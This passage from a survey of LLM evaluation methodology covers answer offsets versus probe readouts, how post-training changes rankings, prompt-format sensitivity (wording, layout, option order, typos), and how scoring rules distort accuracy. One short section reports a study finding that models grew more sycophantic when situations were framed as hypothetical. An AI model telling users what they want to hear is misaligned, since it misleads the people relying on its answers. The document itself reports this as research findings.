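*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger gap. It used 80 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect with prompts that contradict common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. Across nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, probes identified the answer supported by the prompt at least 96.9% of the time. The models themselves gave that answer between 35.0% and 52.5% of the time.

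Ding and Zhang don't report the margin's AUC, but their other figures make it possible to test whether an offset explains the gap. The right answer was Yes for 38 questions and No for 42. If a model ranked the questions perfectly and merely had its threshold in the wrong place, the number of times it answered Yes would determine its accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B answered Yes 56 times. With a perfect ranking, those would include all 38 questions where Yes was right, and its 24 No answers would also be right, for an accuracy of 78%. The same calculation for other sizes of Qwen2.5 gives:

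| Model | Yes answers (of 80) | Accuracy with a perfect ranking | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 34 | 95% | 38% |
| 1.5B | 80 | 48% | 48% |
| 7B | 56 | 78% | 50% |
| 14B | 64 | 68% | 53% |
| 32B | 15 | 71% | 49% |
| 72B | 74 | 55% | 50% |

An offset could explain the 1.5B model's score and perhaps the 72B model's. It can't explain the other models' scores, because those models gave both answers but rarely did better than chance. The 0.5B model did worse than chance. The margin probably contained little useful information for most of these models, and the evidence favors the view that only the probe was informative.

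But the probe may have detected something other than the answer. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label it learned was partly confounded with question format. When they rewrote the questions in five ways and tested each probe on the other versions, accuracy averaged 67% and was sometimes no better than guessing. They also built a set of controlled questions to rule out shortcuts. The probe and Qwen2.5 14B's answers were both right on all of these, so the questions best suited to testing the probe show no gap between what it detects and what the model answers.

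Ding and Zhang blame the Yes/No format because Qwen2.5 7B scored 26% when asked whether one thing caused another, but 99% when asked to choose between two causal directions labelled A and B. But the right answer was always Yes in the first format and always A in the second, so a model that always wrote A would have scored 100% in the second. Switching the two options for half the questions would show whether the model's answers depended on the direction or the letter.

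### How post-training changes the readout

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant through post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six pretrained models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions, using probes and the margins between the two possible answers.

One task was to judge whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median AUC of about 0.83 for short chat messages and 0.97 for newspaper articles, but the models' margins were often near or below chance. After post-training, the margin of Qwen3 8B had an AUC of only about 0.24 on the newspaper articles, so it usually favoured "AI" more strongly for the human texts. Laubrock points out that a misplaced threshold, the explanation Villuri and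 colleagues proposed, can't produce this reversal. Villuri and colleagues saw the same kind of reversal with arbitrary letters.

Post-training made the ranking worse in 14 of 18 comparisons on this task. On another task, it did the opposite. The models had to judge negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes on all six pretrained models separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Converted to AUC, the results for the models' own margins were:

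| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The pretrained Gemma models are harder to judge, because they gave "True" and "False" a combined probability of less than a third.

Before post-training, Apertus and OLMo 2 both answered "False" to almost every statement, so their written answers looked equally useless. Moving the threshold would have helped OLMo 2 but not Apertus, because Apertus's margin tended to be higher for false statements than for true ones. A probe trained on statements without negation also reversed true and false when applied to the negated ones, as if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together. Apertus may have based its answers on the same feature,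 which would explain its reversed ranking.

To find where fine-tuning made the difference, Laubrock copied hidden states from the fine-tuned models into the pretrained ones. Copying only the states at the positions after the statement, halfway through the layers, repaired the answers of both Apertus and OLMo 2. This suggests that fine-tuning changed how the models used the statement to produce an answer. In OLMo 2, copying the statement's own hidden states a few layers earlier transferred 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed those states too.

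The training examples can determine whether a model's answers lean toward the right label or the wrong one. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 news articles correctly labelled as human or AI. The model then judged other news articles almost perfectly, but its ranking of chat messages fell to an AUC of about 0.34, compared with 0.44 after training with random labels. Features that indicate AI writing in the news articles seem to indicate human writing in the chats. A ranking below chance may therefore come from applying a rule that works well on another kind of text.

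Worked examples can also improve the ranking itself, as well as move the threshold. In this study, sixteen labelled examples improved the ranking in 8 of 11 tests on chat messages, while two examples hardly helped. Offsets can also be present before post-training. Villuri and colleagues found an offset of 2.6 standard deviations in the pretrained version of their 0.6B model.

### Larger models and longer answers

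Villuri and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the offset disappeared by 4 billion. Other researchers have found one-sided answers in much larger models. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models of up to 70 billion parameters whether it would be wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. Within most model families, larger models were better at telling good uses from bad ones. But size didn't determine where the threshold lay, and two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model were biased in opposite directions.

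A model that answers "No" too often when asked whether to use a tool may be biased against using it, or it may favour the word "No". Dong and colleagues separated these by also asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant going ahead. For 4 of 16 models, a preference for the word accounted for nearly all of the apparent bias against using the tool. The other 12 were still biased against using it after the researchers removed the effect of the word preference.

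In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on questions such as whether "probably" implies "might". They measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where the correct answer was Yes and questions where it was No, and used the lower of the two as its score, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance.

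The closed model Claude Opus 4.6 seems to show an offset. In a pilot test by Laubrock, it identified at most 16% of the AI-written chat messages, even though it had written some of them itself. Yet its confidence ratings ranked the messages with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. The ratings of a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, ranked them the wrong way round.

Most of these tasks are artificial, with conclusions, mazes or statements built to have one certain answer. Villuri and colleagues didn't test whether their results hold for natural questions with less certain labels. The two-answer format can also affect a model's answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that rewording questions as yes-or-no questions significantly changed the responses of five models, including GPT-4o.

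A longer answer has no single margin to correct, because each token has its own set of alternatives. This is why a fixed adjustment did little to fix the copying errors that Zhang and colleagues studied.

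## How wording, layout and order change a score

Every prompt template involves choices unrelated to the task, such as whether a colon follows the word "Answer" or which option comes first. Many of these choices have little effect on a model's accuracy, but some have changed it by more than 70 percentage points.

### Changes that leave the task the same

Researchers have mostly studied six kinds of change. Here is one question in its original form and with each change applied:

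| Change | Prompt |
|---|---|
| None | Answer with one letter. Which metal is liquid at room temperature? A. copper B. mercury C. zinc Answer: |
| Paraphrase | Give the letter of the right option. At room temperature, which metal is a liquid? A. copper B. mercury C. zinc Answer: |
| Punctuation and spacing | Answer with one letter. Which metal is liquid at room temperature? A) copper; B) mercury; C) zinc; ANSWER - |
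| Order of options | Answer with one letter. Which metal is liquid at room temperature? A. mercury B. zinc C. copper Answer: |
| Position of the instruction | Which metal is liquid at room temperature? A. copper B. mercury C. zinc Answer with one letter. Answer: |
| Typing errors | Answer with one letter. Wich metal is liqiud at room temprature? A. copper B. mercury C. zinc Answer: |
| Framing | You are a chemistry teacher. Answer with one letter. Which metal is liquid at room temperature? A. copper B. mercury C. zinc Answer: |

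The right answer is always mercury, but its letter changes from B to A when the tester reorders the options. In a few-shot prompt, the tester can also reorder the examples.

Researchers need to check that a change to a question leaves the task the same. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept a change if the right answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to answer it. They had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions with typing errors, missing common words, or words split or run together. It found only five that had lost crucial information, for example through damage to a phrase like "greater than".

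Paraphrasing is riskier because it can change the correct answer. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) had GPT-4o reword true mathematical theorems, then checked 15 rewordings that changed connecting phrases. Seven wrongly stated that a one-way implication held in both directions. Models that correctly answered "false" to these were marked wrong because the answer key still listed them as true.

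### The first large measurements

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the layout of prompts: separators, spaces, capital letters and the numbering of options. They tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification tasks, with 10 random layouts per task and the same instruction and worked examples each time. The median gap between a model's best and worst layout was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

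In one task, a model had to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" in the prompt raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Random guessing would be expected to score 25%, far above the 4%. Badly formatted answers can't explain the low score, because the scoring took whichever allowed answer the model rated most likely. A strong preference for one rare label could explain it.

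Small edits to a prompt's layout didn't reliably have small effects on accuracy. Sclar and colleagues made chains of three layouts, each one edit away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose at both steps or fell at both steps. It did in about a third of the chains, which is the share expected if the three scores were in random order.

The spread also depends on how many layouts a tester tries. Trying 20 instead of 10 is expected to widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. With 320 layouts, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, though the two models' answers were scored differently.

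### Thousands of versions of each question

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) varied several choices at once. It took 100 questions from each of 78 multiple-choice datasets and combined six ways of labelling the options, seven separators, six orders, 13 phrasings, and zero or five worked examples. That makes 6,552 prompts per question. DOVE contains 250 million answers from open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

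The most extreme result came from an OLMo model on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. Its accuracy ranged from 1% to 99%, depending on the prompt. This range probably reflects the order of the options more than the model's common sense. One of the six orders always put the right answer first, so a model that always chose the first option would score 100% with that order and close to zero with any order that always put the right answer elsewhere.

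Averaging over all the other choices shows the effect of a single choice better. On this measure, phrasing alone changed the accuracy of Mistral 7B by 8%. The best prompt also differed between models. The OLMo model did best when Greek letters labelled the options, but these were only the third-best labels for Mistral. A tester therefore can't make a comparison fair just by using one good template for every model.

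A benchmark's original prompt can give an unusually high score. In 35 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, Mistral's score with the original prompt was more than one standard deviation above its average over all prompts.

Models failed some questions under every prompt, and Habba and colleagues suggest treating such questions as inherently hard for the model that failed them. But all the prompts were multiple-choice, so the format could still be the cause.

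### Moving the instruction

Papers rarely report whether the instruction comes before or after the text it applies to. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested ten instruction-trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 items from each of five benchmarks. For the five main models, they compared a prompt that put the instruction and the list of labels before the text with the average of three prompts that kept the instruction next to the question. These are the percentages correct on two short classification tasks, sorting news items by topic (AG News) and judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2):

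| Model | AG News, adjacent | AG News, moved | SST-2, adjacent | SST-2, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7 | 27.6 | 84.2 | 62.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 81.8 | 47.4 | 92.1 | 86.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.7 | 33.8 | 92.3 | 48.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.9 | 41.6 | 88.4 | 43.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.2 | 66.0 | 89.7 | 83.2 |

Accuracy fell in all ten cases, by 6.1 to 47.1 points. Llama's 27.6% on AG News is close to the 25% expected from guessing among its four topics, so a tester who saw only that score would conclude that the model can hardly sort news. On two sets of exam-style reasoning questions, the same change raised or lowered accuracy by at most about 6 points.

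Position may not account for the whole loss. The paper's printed templates are for the reasoning questions, and in them the wording changes along with the position. One of the three comparison prompts also included worked examples. A cleaner test would move the same sentence and change nothing else.

### Typing errors and stray characters

Brittlebench includes two closed frontier models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the latter with minimal reasoning. Romanou and colleagues altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how far accuracy fell under the most damaging change of each kind. The average drops in percentage points were:

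| Model | Word-level errors | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

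Padding means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt. Added text includes personas and emotional phrases. Word-level errors include typing errors and words split or run together. These errors lowered every model's score by between 6 and 10 points, but each word had a 50% chance of getting a typing error, a far higher rate than most users'.

Romanou and colleagues also separate the effect of the prompt from the difficulty of the questions. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p_i be the share of versions of question i that the model gets right. The variance of Y then has two parts:

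$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_i(p_i) + \operatorname{E}_i\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right]$$

The variance in whether a model answers correctly has two parts: variance between questions and variance between versions of the same question. The first is large when some questions are reliably easier than others. The second is large when the model answers the same question correctly in some versions and incorrectly in others. Suppose a model answers four questions, getting two right in every version, one right in half of its versions, and one right in none. The variance between questions is 0.172 and the variance between versions is 0.063, so the prompt accounts for 27% of the total.

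The prompt's share was about half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the two closed models. These shares are upper limits. The models answered each version only once, so any randomness in their answers counts as an effect of the prompt.

The prompt's share would also be close to 100% for a model that guessed at random, because no question would be reliably easier for it than another. On GPQA, a benchmark of very hard science questions, the prompt's share was over half. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached a similar level of competence on GPQA and now differ in robustness, but frequent guessing would produce the same figure.

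### How often a new prompt reverses a comparison

The changes in these studies affected some models more than others, which can change how the models rank. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's film-review test, Gemma 3 4B was the best of the five models when the instruction was next to the review and the second worst when it was moved.

Sclar and colleagues measured how often changing a prompt's layout reversed which of two models scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points under one layout, switching to another gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

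Brittlebench found that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That looks much worse than the previous figure, but the two needn't conflict, because six models form 15 pairs and one swap is enough to alter the ranking. If each pair had an independent 6.4% chance of swapping, 63% of rankings would change. Real swaps aren't independent, so this calculation is only an illustration. Padding the prompt with quotation marks or line breaks disturbed the rankings most, while extra spaces around punctuation barely affected them.

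Which model does better can also depend on the paraphrase. When Thomas and Thomas reversed a comparison, for example by turning "√x ≥ 0" into "0 ≤ √x", Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 16.7% of the items wrong and GPT-4o got none wrong. When they replaced a term with its definition, GPT-4o got 10% wrong and Claude got 6% wrong. They treat the sharpest reversals in ranking with caution because the smallest groups had only about 25 items.

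Flawed rewordings can also distort a ranking. Thomas and Thomas checked the 129 groups of questions in the MathCheck benchmark and found four faulty rewordings. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning alters a prompt more than rewording does, and it can also change how models rank. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the top two models swapped places depending on whether the prompt asked for reasoning. The shifts in rank became smaller after a correction that shuffled the answer options in one benchmark.

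### Whether size, training or reasoning helps

It would be convenient if sensitivity were only a problem for small models. The evidence for this is mixed.

Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable link between model size and prompt spread, with correlations from −0.24 to 0.47 across the five benchmarks. On film reviews, Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had a spread of 8.4 points, while the larger Mistral 7B had a spread of 50.0. But the study tested only ten models, all of them small, and with that number a correlation would have to exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant. The study shows that size is a poor guide to spread within this range, but it provides little evidence about models a hundred times larger.

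In Brittlebench, larger models lost less than smaller ones from some prompt changes, but size made little difference with others. Padding lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score twice as much as the 70B version's. Word-level errors lowered all the models' scores by similar amounts, and GPT-5 lost about as much as the smallest open models.

*ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured prompt sensitivity separately for each question. The score is the share of prompt pairs in which the model is right under one prompt and wrong under the other. If a model fails under one of 12 prompts, 11 of the 66 pairs disagree, and the score is 0.17. Llama 3 70B was the least sensitive of the eight open models, which fits the abstract's claim that larger models are more robust, but the 7, 14 and 72 billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5 scored similarly to one another.

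A more capable model can be more sensitive to the prompt. On a set of programming problems, GPT-4o solved more than Llama 3 70B on average (80% against 71%) but had a higher sensitivity score (0.15 against 0.07). On problems that were hard for Llama, it tended to fail whatever the prompt, while GPT-4o often succeeded under some prompts. In such cases, sensitivity is a sign of capability that a test with a single prompt might miss.

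Training a model to follow instructions doesn't remove its sensitivity to the prompt. Sclar and colleagues found large spreads in scores for both the ordinary and the instruction-trained versions of Falcon 7B. Worked examples in the prompt help more. Zhuo and colleagues found that adding the first example reduced sensitivity the most, and that larger models gained more from further examples. In DOVE, five examples also narrowed the range of scores, but often left it wider than 20 points.

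Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only a little. Three kinds of word-level error lowered its score by an average of 2.8 points without reasoning and 2.4 points with it, although reasoning raised accuracy overall. Thomas and Thomas tested rewordings of 43 theorems that all nine of their models judged correctly in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 misjudged at least one rewording for 5% of these theorems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 42%. Nearly all of Haiku's errors persisted when they sampled its answers eight times, so they weren't random slips. The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini ranked in the middle on these theorems but were the most consistent on a harder set, so reasoning may help more when the question requires it.

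### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree about how much wording matters partly because they measure its effect differently. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering any version of any question correctly, independently each time. It will get about 5% of its answers wrong with any one wording, but if each question is asked in six wordings, about 26% of the questions will have at least one wrong answer. On a test of 1,000 questions, the model's best and worst scores across the six wordings will typically differ by less than 2 points. One researcher could report the 26% and another the gap of less than 2 points for the same model.

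The studies also reword different kinds of text. Romanou and colleagues reworded ordinary exam questions and found that paraphrases did little harm to most models. Thomas and Thomas reworded mathematical statements, where a small change can affect whether the statement is true, and found that some paraphrases did a lot of harm. An unnoticed error in a rewording makes a model look inconsistent when it has answered a different question.

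Near-perfect scores leave little room for a spread, so a strong model can look stable on an easy benchmark and sensitive on a hard one. Some researchers argue that much of the measured sensitivity is an artefact of rigid scoring, and Karmakar and Chatterjee had to exclude one prompt from the spread because of an error in their scorer. The widest spread in their study, 91.6 points, came from a small DeepSeek R1 model trained to reason before it answers. The test cut responses off after 32 tokens, which may have stopped the model before it reached an answer.

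### Tests of tendencies

Prompt wording can also affect tests that measure tendencies rather than capability. In mid-2026, a small study tested 14 models, including frontier ones, with questions about honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It used seven basic prompts and 26 variations in tone, framing and layout. The results were noisy. More capable models weren't consistently steadier, and larger wording changes didn't consistently have larger effects.

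On sycophancy, though, almost every model's score changed more between variations of a prompt than between repeats of the same one. Presenting the situation as hypothetical consistently made the models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones.

*PersistBench* (2026) reports more stable behaviour in one test of how often models let remembered information leak into unrelated contexts. Paraphrasing changed the failure rate from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. But the check used only 50 items, and the overall rate can stay stable even when individual answers flip in opposite directions.

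### What has been tested about the causes

The most direct evidence is for offsets. Villuri and colleagues measured them on yes-or-no questions, where they explain some failures in small models. Nobody has shown that offsets explain the drops in Brittlebench.

Zhuo and colleagues found that models are less confident on the questions where they are more sensitive to the prompt. InternLM2-20B gave its preferred option an average probability of 0.88 on the least sensitive questions and 0.53 on the most sensitive ones. Narrow margins between a model's top choices, like those behind many copying errors, would produce this pattern. But this is a correlation from three models on one benchmark, and unfamiliar questions might cause both the low confidence and the sensitivity.

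A prompt's layout can also be detected from a model's hidden states. A classifier using LLaMA-2-7B's hidden states identified which of ten layouts a prompt used at least 98% of the time. The prompt spread tended to be larger when the layouts were easier to tell apart. Sclar and colleagues didn't alter the hidden states to see whether the answers changed, so the differences the classifier detected may not be what changes the scores.

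Memorised wording may also explain why scores change when a question is rephrased. *SPENCE* (2026) tested models on translating questions into database queries. On three older benchmarks, accuracy fell as paraphrases moved further from the original wording, but on a newer one it hardly changed. The older questions may have leaked into the training data, though other differences between the benchmarks could also explain the result.

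The remaining explanations are guesses. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that when the instruction is separated from a single sentence, the prompt may not make clear whether the model should classify the sentence or continue it. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases did little harm because a language model wrote them, and its standardised wording may be easier for other models to process. Typing errors and extra spaces also change how the tokenizer splits the text, which could matter as much as the errors themselves. A tester could check this by comparing errors that change many tokens with errors that change only a few.

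## How collecting and scoring answers changes a result

The same reply to the same prompt can count as right in one test and wrong in another, because testers collect and mark answers in different ways. Some of the prompt sensitivity researchers have reported comes from this step and not from the models.

### Four ways to obtain an answer

Take the earlier question about which metal is liquid at room temperature, with the options A. copper, B. mercury and C. zinc. A tester who can see the logits doesn't need the model to write anything. The tester can add each option to the prompt in turn and choose the one whose tokens have the highest total log-probability:

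$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, a is the option and a_t is the option's t-th token. Every extra token lowers the total, so long options are at a disadvantage. A one-token option with a probability of 0.10 beats a two-token option whose tokens each have a probability of 0.30, because 0.30 × 0.30 is 0.09. If the tester averages over tokens instead, the longer option wins.

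On healthcare exam questions, *HEAD-QA v2* (2025) reports notably lower accuracy from scoring each answer option separately than from ordinary prompting. One likely reason is that separate scoring prevents the model from ruling out the other options.

A method that needs less computation compares only the probabilities of A, B and C as the next token. It works best if the model would start its reply with a letter, but many replies start with a word such as "The". Suppose "The" has a probability of 96%, B has 2%, and A and C have 1% each. The tester could report the model's confidence in B as 2%, or as 50% after rescaling the three letters' probabilities to add up to 100%. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that this choice shifted their measure of how well confidence matches accuracy by about 0.11 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. To make a letter more likely to come next, Song, Mahowald and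 Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ended each prompt with "My answer is".

Other testers let the model write a reply. A program can then extract the answer using fixed rules, or a second language model can judge whether the reply matches the reference answer. Suppose the model replies, "A metal that is liquid at room temperature is mercury, so the answer is B."

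| Scoring rule | What counts as the answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The whole reply must be "B" | The whole sentence | Wrong |
| Take the first character | A | Wrong |
| Take the letter after "the answer is" | B | Right |
| Take the last capital letter that stands alone | B | Right |
| Ask a judge to compare the reply with "B. mercury" | Mercury | Right |

The first-character rule mistakes the word "A" for a choice of copper.

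### A scoring error that looked like a loss of ability

Karmakar and Chatterjee found an error of this kind in their own work. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, their five main models averaged between 70.5% and 89.7% under four ordinary prompts. When told to reason step by step, the same models scored between 9.8% and 19.8%.

The scoring program accepted a reply only if the reply, or its last non-empty line, began with the right letter. With the reasoning prompt, models opened with words such as "Looking" or "Let" and put the letter inside a sentence. Karmakar and Chatterjee marked the same replies again with a program that searched for phrases such as "the correct answer is B". They also tried adding "Final answer:" to each reply and making the model choose one of the four letters. These are the percentages correct:

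| Model | Ordinary prompts | Reasoning, original rule | Reasoning, phrase search | Reasoning, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.1 | 9.8 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2 | 18.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.5 | 19.8 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.3 | 12.8 | 74.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.7 | 10.4 | 71.0 | 89.6 |

The phrase search recovered 94% of the lost accuracy on average. Forcing the model to answer with a letter recovered slightly more than all of it, but this is more than rescoring because the model writes a new answer. The two methods differed most for Qwen, whose repetitive replies interfered with the phrase search.

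The researchers' code had another rule for measuring confidence. It took the first character if that was a valid letter, and otherwise searched backwards for a letter standing alone. This rule gave scores between 47.2% and 71.2% on the same replies, and it would have marked the mercury reply wrong.

All the original scores with the reasoning prompt were below the 25% expected from guessing, the same warning sign as in the rhyming task.

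### How much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring caused much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1-mini, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, rigid scoring compared the probabilities the model gave to the options, which was possible only for the four open models. On questions about stories, it counted the words an answer shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" got half credit when the reference was "50 years". Hua and colleagues then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the models' written answers.

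On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the rigid method, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Model rankings also varied less with the judge on most benchmarks. In this table, a rank correlation of 1 means that every template ranks the models in the same order. For the last column, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

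| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA (hard science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA (facts) | not tested | 0.81 | 88% |

The templates may explain why comparing option probabilities did so badly. In five of the 12 multiple-choice templates, the model has to write a phrase before its choice, such as "The answer is [choice]", and in four the options have numbers instead of letters. The probability of a bare letter right after such a prompt is a poor guide to what the model will write. On ARC-Challenge, just switching from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of the four open models.

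On MATH, where the rule-based scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, its rankings were as stable as the judge's, so a judge isn't always necessary. The effect of using a judge also appears in an older model, Llama 2 7B, where it cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%.

The judge also seems reliable. Replacing it with GPT-4o-mini barely changed the ARC-Challenge results. Three students marked 3,600 answers, and their majority verdicts agreed with the judge's with a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Agreement was weaker on the story questions, at 0.67.

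But the human marks also show that some sensitivity remains. Across all six benchmarks, 27% of questions were right under some templates and wrong under others, though one differing reply out of 12 is enough to put a question in this group. Agreement between templates had a kappa of 0.81. Two right-or-wrong verdicts would disagree by chance at most half the time, so two templates disagree on at most about 9% of questions on average. For GPQA, the limit is about 16%.

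Average accuracy can hide changes in which items a model passes. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on tool calls, in which a model must request the right function from a piece of software. Rewording the prompts moved each model's accuracy by no more than about 2 points but changed which items it passed. Rewording typically caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning the same prompt.

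Some of the largest effects in earlier studies may still be partly due to scoring. Sclar and colleagues compared the probabilities of the allowed answers, a method that Hua and colleagues criticise. Karmakar and Chatterjee report repairs only for the reasoning prompt, so part of the accuracy lost when they moved the instruction might also be due to their scorer.

Scoring can't explain every case, though. Any judge would have marked half of the small model's 1,200 YES answers wrong, yet the model became much more accurate when the prompt included worked examples. Rigid scoring probably explains most of the spread in average accuracy that Hua and colleagues measured, but prompts still affect individual answers, and some prompt changes affect the average too.

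### Asking about a sentence or measuring its probability

Researchers who study grammar in language models face a similar choice. They can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, such as "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or they can check which sentence the model considers more probable. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared these methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023). They tried three kinds of question on six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, and measuring probabilities nearly always gave the better score. The two methods also agreed less as the task became less like predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that when a model answers a prompted question wrongly, that isn't conclusive evidence that it lacks the grammar. They didn't give the models worked examples, though these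 might have helped.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) borrows the term "task demands" from child psychology for the extra difficulties a test adds, such as having to understand the question. Hu and Frank tested 13 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, none with instruction training. They compared asking the models questions with measuring the models' probabilities. They also compared having the models write an answer with having them choose between fixed answers.

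The less demanding method usually gave higher scores, and its advantage tended to shrink as models grew. The link between model size and this advantage was statistically significant on three of the four tasks. In one 7-billion-parameter model, abilities also appeared earlier in training when tested with the less demanding methods. A tester who used only the more demanding method might credit a larger model with a new ability when it had only become better at handling that method.

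Having a model choose between fixed answers can also make it look better than it is. In one of Hu and Frank's puzzles, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. On puzzles like this, small models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but they gave other, unusual answers a much higher probability. A test that compared only the right and tempting answers would count this as a success, even though the models would probably write neither.

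Song and colleagues later tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. Models below 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers measured probabilities, but larger ones did better when asked directly. The two methods agreed only weakly on individual items, with a kappa of about 0.25, so they may not measure quite the same thing.

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, extended the comparison to 101 languages, using sentence pairs that differ in agreement, such as "acts" and "act". These are the average percentages correct for four of their models:

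| Model | Pretrained, probability | Pretrained, asked | Post-trained, probability | Post-trained, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 54.5 | 79.2 | 57.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.2 | 73.2 | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 83.5 | 81.9 | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.6 | 84.4 | 76.1 | 82.3 |

Llama scored little above chance when asked about agreement but higher when scored by its probabilities, so a tester who only asked questions would underestimate it. The post-trained Gemma 4 scored higher on questions than on probabilities, mainly because post-training lowered its probability score by 9.5 points. Chen and Jumelet interpret such drops as a loss of grammatical competence, but they scored the post-trained models' sentences inside a chat format, where an assistant would rarely write a lone sentence. Adding a short English introduction raised Gemma 4's probability score from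 76.1% to 79.8%, so at least part of the drop came from the set-up.

The probability a model gives a sentence reflects more than its grammar. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) points out that a sentence may get a higher probability because it is grammatical or because such text is common.

### Failures in the software around the model

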